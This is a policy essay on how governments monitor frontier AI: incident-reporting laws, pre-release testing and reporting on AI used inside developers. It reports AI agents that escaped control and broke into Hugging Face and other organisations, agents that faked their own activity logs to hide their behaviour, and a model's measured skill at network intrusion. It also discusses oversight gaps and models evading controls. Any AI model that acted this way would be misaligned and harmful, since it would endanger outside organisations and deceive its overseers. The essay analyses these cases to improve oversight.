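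A report would have added little in this case, because OpenAI had gone public two weeks before that deadline, sooner than any of these laws would have required a report on a non-lethal incident. The incident rules also wouldn't have made OpenAI tell the victim, Hugging Face, because they require reports only to governments. Hugging Face needed the information most, and had already stopped the attack by the time it learned the source.

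A bigger problem is that the reporting deadlines run from when a developer discovers an incident. A company that monitors its models badly discovers fewer incidents and so has less to report. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing. It found these cases by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). If SB 53 had covered these hacks, the 15-day deadline would have run from the review, however old the hacks were, and the incident rule would not have required Anthropic to do the review.

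### What the laws have produced so far

Nobody outside the state government knows how many incident reports California has received. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in 2027. These may be vague, because so few companies are large enough to report that almost any useful detail could reveal which one did.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that none of the frontier companies met the law's incident thresholds when it passed. A developer could therefore have obeyed the law all year without filing anything.

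The public has seen more from the duty to publish. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card, a document that leading companies were already publishing with their models, so the law mainly made existing practice compulsory. But the attorney general can now seek a fine if a large developer makes a materially misleading statement or breaks its own safety framework.

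Two enforcement matters are public, and neither has led to a publicly announced penalty. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Separately, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

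Most of what the public learned about runaway agents in 2026 came from disclosures that California's incident rule did not require. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all described cases in which their agents entered other organisations' systems. This is some evidence that companies will disclose incidents without a legal order. But Hugging Face announced the best-known breach before OpenAI knew that it was the source. Mission Local cites a September Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website earlier, in May, and that the company had not told the public. Companies that disclose voluntarily also choose which cases to disclose.

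### Are the definitions too narrow?

After the breach, the Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53 by saying that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible, since the state has no use for a report on every phishing email or stolen laptop. But a break-in at another company by autonomous agents is the sort of event the legislature had in mind when it listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that justified the law.

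A better argument for the law is that regulation should start with disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. This argument is good, but it counts against the narrow definition of an incident, because a law meant to gather evidence has a serious fault if it misses one of the most informative incidents of its first year. The Carnegie report also says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

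Governor Gavin Newsom's office replied to critics that the state designed SB 53 to change as threats do. The law includes a yearly review, the first due by 1 January 2027, but the Department of Technology only has to consider the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Changing the definition of a critical safety incident will take a separate effort.

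Two proposals would do that. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face incident, but it might not cover agents that take over a website without touching anything confidential, or that defeat only their own developer's controls. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and create a power to order emergency shutdowns. The state legislature would still have to turn these recommendations into law.

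### Near misses, overlapping rules and overworked staff

The warning signs that OpenAI missed before July are a good argument for requiring developers to report near misses. If OpenAI had been required to report its agents' earlier escapes, somebody outside the company might have asked why they kept happening. Its own staff might also have examined them more closely. SB 53 covers a near miss only if it involves deception and a higher catastrophic risk. The EU's list is also mostly harms that have already happened, though a security breach can count before it causes further harm.

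The main objection is that officials would receive too many reports. Models often try forbidden things in testing, and testers frequently want them to. If every attempt had to be reported, officials would receive thousands of trivial reports and might overlook a serious one. As a rough guide to the scale, Anthropic's review found three intrusions in more than 141,000 runs. A rule limited to agents that reach somebody else's systems would have produced only three reports, while a rule covering every attempt to get around a safeguard could have produced many more.

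So whether there are too few staff depends on what the law requires developers to report. Under SB 53's current definition, the Office of Emergency Services probably has few reports to read and more trouble judging whether it is receiving the right ones. It has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie report. If California also requires reports of near misses, the office will need more people like him and a way to sort urgent reports from routine ones. The Carnegie report counts sorting incident information among the design choices that will shape the system for years.

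*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a different complaint, that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. More staff to read reports would do little to uncover incidents that companies hide.

The overlap between the laws burdens developers, though the burden is easy to exaggerate. From January, a large developer could have to report a serious incident separately to California, New York and the European Union, each with its own deadline, form and definition. Writing the reports is a small burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. Deciding whether an event qualifies is harder, and the company may need the same engineers to help decide while they are trying to contain the damage. A single report that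 all three governments accepted would solve most of the problem without lowering any of their standards.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state one, even if the federal rule doesn't require a report to California. Designating a federal rule could therefore spare companies some paperwork, but California could stop receiving the information itself.

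### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Congress has not passed such a rule, but Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed one in the AI Incident Reporting Act. He introduced the bill on 25 June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face breach became public. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) recorded him as the only sponsor and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce as the first committee to receive the bill. His office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* argues that the United States has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced AI system.

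The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Department decide which models to cover, giving particular weight to their capabilities. Developers would have seven days to report an event once they knew, or reasonably believed, that it had happened. The list of reportable events is much broader than California's and includes attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, credible attempts to steal model weights, and signs that a model can, unprompted, speed up AI research in ways that threaten national security or public safety.

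It also includes dangerous capabilities that nobody has used, such as finding weaknesses in widely used digital infrastructure on a scale that threatens national security. This would probably have covered the encryption discoveries that the companies told the government about in private, and legally required the companies to report them by a deadline.

The bill would require developers to report some near misses. A developer would have to report a serious event that was likely to happen but didn't, if the reason was unrelated to its own safeguards, such as an outsider stepping in. If the safeguards prevented the event, this clause would not require a report. This limits the number of reports and picks out the cases where protection failed, but officials would hear less about safeguards that only just worked.

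The Commerce Department would have to inform ten congressional leaders of every report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if there were an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The ten are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chairs of six committees. Because chairs come from the majority, a party that controlled both chambers would hold eight of the ten positions. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's report would have been due on 27 July. If Commerce had received it that day, it would have had to inform the leaders by 26 August, or by 29 July if it judged the risk to be ongoing.

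This would help Congress notice if an agency fails to act on a warning. It would also increase the risk of leaks, because politicians would hear about individual reports and not just totals. The bill does not specify how much detail Commerce would have to pass on, so the department could limit that risk by leaving out the technical details.

A company that failed to report could be fined up to $2 million for each day the violation continued. In exchange for reporting, a company would be protected from having the report used as evidence against it in court, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate it or bring an enforcement action. Officials could still act to prevent harm, enforce the reporting duty itself and take action against the company using evidence they had obtained independently.

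The protection should make companies more candid, especially about embarrassing failures that nobody else has noticed. But independent evidence of those failures is also the hardest to find. A state regulator could learn from a report that a developer's safeguards were inadequate but be unable to use that knowledge to require better ones. If California designated this law as a substitute for its own incident rule, the state might not even receive the report. The FRONTIER Act, a competing federal bill, would shorten the deadline to 72 hours.

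## Should governments test models before release, and which agency should do it?

The EU's threshold notice does not show what a model will be able to do. Someone has to use the model to find that out, so governments ask developers for pre-release access, which lets a public testing body try it before launch. This access alone is monitoring, but it becomes control once a developer cannot launch until officials are satisfied. Americans spent much of 2026 arguing about whether that had already happened.

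### What the testers get

In the United States, CAISI, which is part of NIST, does most of this work. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The announcement does not mention a minimum testing period or a power to delay a launch.

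Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards, or none. If a tester asks the ordinary version to attack a bank's software and it refuses, the tester learns something about its refusals but very little about its ability. Anyone who got around the safeguards could still use any ability it has. Testers therefore need a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and a version with them to measure how hard it is to misuse.

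Staff from other agencies can join the tests through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work can take place in classified facilities. Access to classified information is probably the best reason for a government to do its own testing. A company cannot easily check whether its model has derived a military secret, because its staff are not supposed to know the secret.

Developers can use the findings to fix problems before launch. UK AISI reportedly found several serious vulnerabilities that could have helped somebody develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before releasing the model. The public gets much less information. CAISI used to publish reports on its reviews, but in June 2026 administration officials told it to pause the reports while the government implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible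 Time* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed sources.

### Britain's tests of Claude Mythos

UK AISI does publish, and its work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos gives a good idea of what a government test can establish. Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, and gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

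The AI Security Institute used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Each of those challenges tests a single skill, whereas a real attack on a company takes dozens of steps in a row. So the institute also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attacker begins by scouting the network and, 32 steps later, controls all of it. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to finish at all, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower,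 which focuses on industrial control systems. (It got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so the result does not show that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment.)

About a month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts is a small sample, and if both versions had the same 45% chance of finishing The Last Ones, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because a single completed run shows that the model can do it.

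The tests may overstate the danger, because the simulated networks had no defenders watching them and Mythos faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The tests may also understate the danger, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker who could afford more tokens would probably get further.

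Test results also go out of date. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, though it is unclear whether this was a one-time jump. By May, April's test results for Mythos were out of date on Cooling Tower, which is a reason to test major updates as well as launches.

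### Executive Order 14409

Mythos worried the Trump administration, which had until then mostly left AI developers alone. In May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is about the release of models more generally. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the following process:

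1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold on it.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models pass the threshold. These are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing would qualify.
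4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before release to the partners, so the public might wait much longer. But 30 days is a maximum, and a one-day test would satisfy the order. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule would have given officials much earlier notice but no access to the model.

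The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that tended to evade its developer's controls, would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI's agreements allow broader national security tests, but the order does not mention CAISI. The order gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through NIST. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed a new group was getting work CAISI already did.

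Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use this part of the order as the legal basis for requiring a licence, but they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

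### The unpublished framework

Agencies had 60 days to turn steps 3 to 5 into a voluntary framework. They met the deadline, but the White House then decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official said the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

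On 4 August the White House showed the framework to a larger group, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that some smaller companies attended but most were apparently not invited. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports their complaint that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies, which can plan a launch around rules their smaller competitors have never seen. The White House had still not released it by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

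According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. That seems backwards on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more for open models. If officials find a problem after launch, a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. One possible defence is that Chinese developers of open models would never hand them to the NSA, so a rule would slow down only their American competitors. This is a reasonable argument against banning open models, but a weaker one against a voluntary test that lasts a month at most.

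There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers could train a model on published test questions or tune it to score just below a published threshold, and some questions may contain working attacks. These reasons do not explain why the public cannot read the confidentiality rules or find out how a company becomes a trusted partner.

### Who gets a model early?

Organisations with early access to a model gain time to repair their systems and a head start over those that have to wait. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos, offered both. The first recipients included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* also lists cybersecurity and financial firms, the Linux Foundation and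 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Most of these choices are easy to defend. When the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, they protect millions of people who don't have access to Mythos. A rural hospital probably has nobody on its staff who could use such a model well, and would gain more from its suppliers' repairs than from access. But several of the companies on the list also develop AI models, so they got an early look at a competitor's best product. Security firms could also use Mythos to improve their products. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, warns that the trusted-partner system may create a privileged tier of companies.

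The government soon wanted a say in the list. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that in April some federal agencies were trying to get Mythos for themselves, even though Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The security concern was plausible, since each extra organisation is another place where a spy or a dishonest employee might reach the model. But the government also hoped to use Mythos, so it was not a neutral judge of who else should have it.

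By July the administration was deciding which companies could use the restricted models of both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to two people who spoke to CNBC. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the White House's position that participation is "voluntary". If the sources are right, officials can give some companies a commercial advantage without publishing their criteria. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, imagines a president who gives his own party's national committee early access before an election and refuses it to the opposition. If a president did this under a secret process, outsiders might never find out.

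A good list would favour organisations whose repairs protect the most other people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what a partner does. Publishing these criteria would reveal nothing about how to attack anyone.

### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress argues that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. Its best evidence is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration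 had agreed to a full launch, which followed the next day.

The administration replies that the process is voluntary under section 3(c) of its order. This reply has some merit. No statute requires developers to submit models, OpenAI agreed to the request, and the delay lasted 13 days. Officials had just learned what Mythos could do, and it would have been careless not to ask about the next model. Google also gave the government access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release, and there are no reports that it needed much persuading.

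The difference between a licence and a request is what happens to a company that goes ahead without approval. This hasn't been tested directly, because no developer has publicly refused a review and then launched a covered model undisturbed. But OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's models off the market, and that probably affected its answer. In September a senior official described prior American review as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", which sounds much more like a general rule than an invitation. Ropes & Gray had predicted in June that voluntary rules of this sort would tend to become requirements.

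For the most capable closed models, then, the think tank's description seems about right. The system also lacks some protections that usually come with a licence. Applicants can normally read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal a refusal. OpenAI had no published criteria to meet, and the public still cannot tell what the government tested during those 13 days or whether it found anything.

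Congress could require testing without requiring approval. Developers would submit their most capable models for, say, 30 days, and could then launch them regardless of the results. Officials would be guaranteed time to test each model, and companies could plan around a known date. The drawback is that if the tests revealed a serious danger, the government would need a separate power to stop the launch, with its own standard of evidence.

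### The NSA, CAISI or a new regulator?

Executive Order 14409 gives the main decision to an intelligence agency. CAISI is the existing civilian alternative. The United States has no independent AI regulator with commissioners whom the president could not easily dismiss, so the column for that option below describes what Congress could create.

| | NSA | CAISI | Independent regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
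| Expertise | Excellent on hacking and encryption, less clear on biology or loss of control | More than 40 model evaluations, but too little money | Would have to recruit against AI companies' salaries |
| Secrecy | Can handle classified attacks, publishes little | Can test in classified facilities and publish, unless officials stop it | Could have a legal duty to publish, but would need staff with security clearances |
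| Independence | Has its own use for undisclosed weaknesses | Answers to the commerce secretary and relies on companies' cooperation | Protected from the president, though industry might still capture it |
| Legal power | Decides which models are covered, cannot demand them | Cannot demand or restrict a model | Whatever Congress grants |

No civilian body knows as much as the NSA about how foreign governments attack computers, and a test without that knowledge would miss some of the most serious threats. But the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American spy agency, and that their governments may object.

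The federation would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as an outside check. They have secure facilities and experienced staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. They do depend on government sponsors, however, and under this proposal the Defense Department would choose which centres take part. They could catch technical errors in the NSA's work, but they might be slow to criticise it in public.

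The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) would put CAISI in charge of evaluation instead. Under its plan, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI, and CISA would supply data on threats. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, as summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would also make CAISI the government's leading body for evaluating frontier models. OpenAI's support is a small reason for caution, since companies may prefer an examiner with no power over them.

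The Atlantic Council also acknowledges that, under its plan, companies may tell CAISI less because what they disclose can lead to a ban. A developer that currently gives CAISI a version of its model without safeguards could instead send the ordinary version and wait to be asked for more. The council proposes that the threshold for a review should not depend on information that companies volunteer. This helps, but testers would also need a legal right to the version they want.

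UK AISI shows how much that right matters. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, and it has published more useful detail about Mythos than any American agency has, but it gets models only because companies agree to share them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The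 Straits Times, 2026). If CAISI's pause on publication was still in force in September, the public had no government test results for the newest American models when they launched.

An independent regulator could have the legal rights that both institutes lack, but it would take years to set up, while the doubling times that UK AISI measured are in months. The EU AI Office is the closest existing example because it can back its demands with large fines, though it is part of the European Commission and so not independent in the American sense.

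For now, CAISI should probably lead the tests, with NSA staff running the classified cyber portion and a different body deciding what to do about the results. That would use the NSA's knowledge without giving a codebreaking agency control over the release of commercial software. It would also cover the biological and loss-of-control risks that the order's benchmark leaves out. But CAISI isn't ready. In July the Atlantic Council described it as underfunded and without a confirmed director, and a single instruction from the White House stopped its public reports. Congress could fix the last problem at little expense by requiring CAISI to publish a summary of every completed test, with the dangerous details removed.

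## What should be reported about AI used inside the companies?

Government testers usually get a model shortly before its release. By then the developer's own staff may have been using it for months, and some models are never released. Officials may hear little about this internal use because most AI rules, including SB 53's requirement for transparency reports, start to apply at release, and the EU's AI Act leaves out research prototypes.

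Greater caution by the companies may have widened this gap. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that catch misuse, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Holding back a dangerous model protects the public from misuse, but under rules tied to release, it also delays when the company has to tell anyone about the model.

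The public got an unusual look at an internal model on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

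OpenAI chose when outsiders learned about this ability. It also had good reasons to publish, because a proof brings prestige and reveals little to competitors. If the same model had found 372 ways to improve OpenAI's training methods, the company would probably have kept them as trade secrets, and no law would have required it to publish them.

### AI that helps to build AI

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research that produces the next AI systems. It matters more than most internal uses because each better model can speed up the research that produces the next one. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, though many reserve the term for when AI builds its successor without human help.

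*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, set out the argument for governing internal deployment before there was much evidence about it. A developer's best system is available inside the company first, and the company has strong commercial reasons to use it for research. If that system hides goals its developer didn't intend, it could weaken the safeguards on its successors or pass those goals on to them. Apollo's other main worry is that a company whose research accelerated in private could gain enormous power before governments or competitors noticed.

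Evidence from 2026 suggests that the first danger is more pressing. OpenAI's agents hid some of their behaviour by faking parts of their own activity logs before the Hugging Face breach. A secret lead, by contrast, is hard to keep when the top American developers are only a few months apart and their employees talk to reporters.

Apollo's proposals would apply a company's safety framework to internal use as well as release. The company would test a model for hidden goals before its staff relied on it, and would set rules on which people and other AI systems could use it, and for what. A dedicated team would apply these rules under an oversight board. Selected government bodies would receive the most important information and help prepare emergency plans. Apollo acknowledged that it knew little about how companies used their systems, which is a good argument for the reporting it proposed.

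Much better evidence came in November 2026 from the evaluation group METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. It reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

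The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it when its models are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which no AI law had required it to make public. Cotra, who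 works at METR but did not work on the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and Constantin writes that Anthropic has since said so too.

### What the laws ask for

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. They must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies (quoted in Kodama and Chen). A developer that fails to send a summary risks a fine.

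The rule is valuable because it covers models the public has never heard of. But it gives the state only a summary of each company's own conclusions, and it doesn't list facts that every summary must include. Officials might be unable to compare two developers' summaries, and neither developer would have to say how much of its research AI does. Three months is also a long interval if METR is right about the pace, because Anthropic would now make about as much progress in that time as it used to make in six months.

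The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about AI research, though its main report comes later. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must send the AI Office a report that covers how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This is close to what should be reported, but a company that never releases the model doesn't have to report it. Kodama and Chen note that signatories must also protect their models against insider threats, including a model that copies out its own weights, and this rule matters before release.

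The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, by Ziosi and others, lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to address. A sensible start would be to replace the open-ended summary with a short list of measurements that every large developer makes in the same way.

### What a useful report would measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that capability benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI does inside research teams. They propose tracking, among other things, how researchers spend their time, what share of the research budget goes to capital such as chips rather than to people, and how often AI systems subvert the work. They want companies and outside organisations to start collecting these figures, with government support.

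The table below adapts this approach to a report for a regulator. Each measure can mislead on its own, so the last column lists a second figure that would make the measure harder to game.

| Measure | What officials would learn | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks done by AI | How far automation has gone | Staff hours those tasks used to take |
| Time and computation saved | Whether research is getting faster | Timed trials with and without the AI |
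| Human review | Whether people still check the work | Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch |
| Incidents | How often AI systems get around controls | Amount of AI activity the company monitored |
| Gap between internal and public models | What may be coming, and how soon | All test scores, and the date internal use began |

The share of tasks sounds like the simplest measure, but it says little about speed. Suppose that AI takes over tasks that used to fill a fraction *f* of research time, and does them *s* times faster. If the steps happen one after another, the whole process speeds up by:

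$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

A company could truthfully report that AI does 80% of its research tasks. If these tasks used to take 80% of research time and AI does them ten times faster, research runs about 3.6 times faster. If they were small jobs that took only 40% of the time, research would run at most about 1.7 times faster, even if AI did them instantly. A company could also change the 80% figure by splitting or combining tasks.

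Asking staff how much time they save is easy but unreliable. In a 2025 trial, METR found that experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Today's tools are far better, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. Savings in computation are hard to interpret too. If a better training method halves the computation needed for a given result, the company may run twice as many experiments, so its total use of chips would not fall.

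Human review is probably the easiest measure to satisfy on paper. An engineer who approves 200 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each, and the company can still report that a person reviewed everything. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies test for this problem by directing an AI system to sabotage experiments and checking whether their normal oversight catches it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that this mostly tests the automated part of the oversight, and argues that none of the proposed metrics shows whether staff understand the research they supervise. That criticism seems right, and it gets more serious as models produce work that is harder for people to follow.

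A low number of incidents can mean that the AI behaved well or that nobody was looking. Anthropic found the three intrusions by its models only when it went back over old test runs. A report of "three incidents" is much more informative if it also gives the number of runs.

The measured gap between internal and public models depends on who picks the tests. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 came from one company's data, so a developer that chose its own method could report almost any trend it liked. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Reporting the gap in months can mislead too, because a three-month lead is twice as large in ability if the pace of progress has doubled.

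Companies may want to exaggerate some things and hide others. A developer might want investors to think its research is accelerating and regulators to think everything is under control. Requiring it to give both the same figures would help, since it could face legal trouble for misleading investors.

*Comprehension Audits* calls the metrics lagging proxies and asks what value would indicate too much risk. Nobody has a convincing answer, and better data cannot settle the question. A company might be in danger when AI does 90% of its research, or only when its staff can no longer explain the results. Trends would still help officials decide where to look, and a sudden change would give them a reason to ask questions.

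### Who would get the figures?

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had criticised SB 53's weak enforcement, proposed a federal framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The framework would let the federal government see more of this work while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

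This requires much less judgement than SB 53's summaries, because a company describes what its AI is doing instead of deciding whether its internal use creates a catastrophic risk. The disadvantage is that the description could reveal how the company does its research. Competitors would want to know which parts of the work AI does well and how the company organises its agents.

A developer may want to keep much of this information private. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing details that could accelerate other developers. This reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the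 most important points.

Kolt and colleagues would send development details only to the government, and that approach also suits reports on AI used inside the companies. Detailed figures could go to a government office that can keep them secret, while the public gets a rough version, such as whether the pace of research has risen by more than half in the past year. The company should also have to notify the government when it starts using a significantly better model internally, rather than wait for the next quarterly report.

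### Amodei's speed limit

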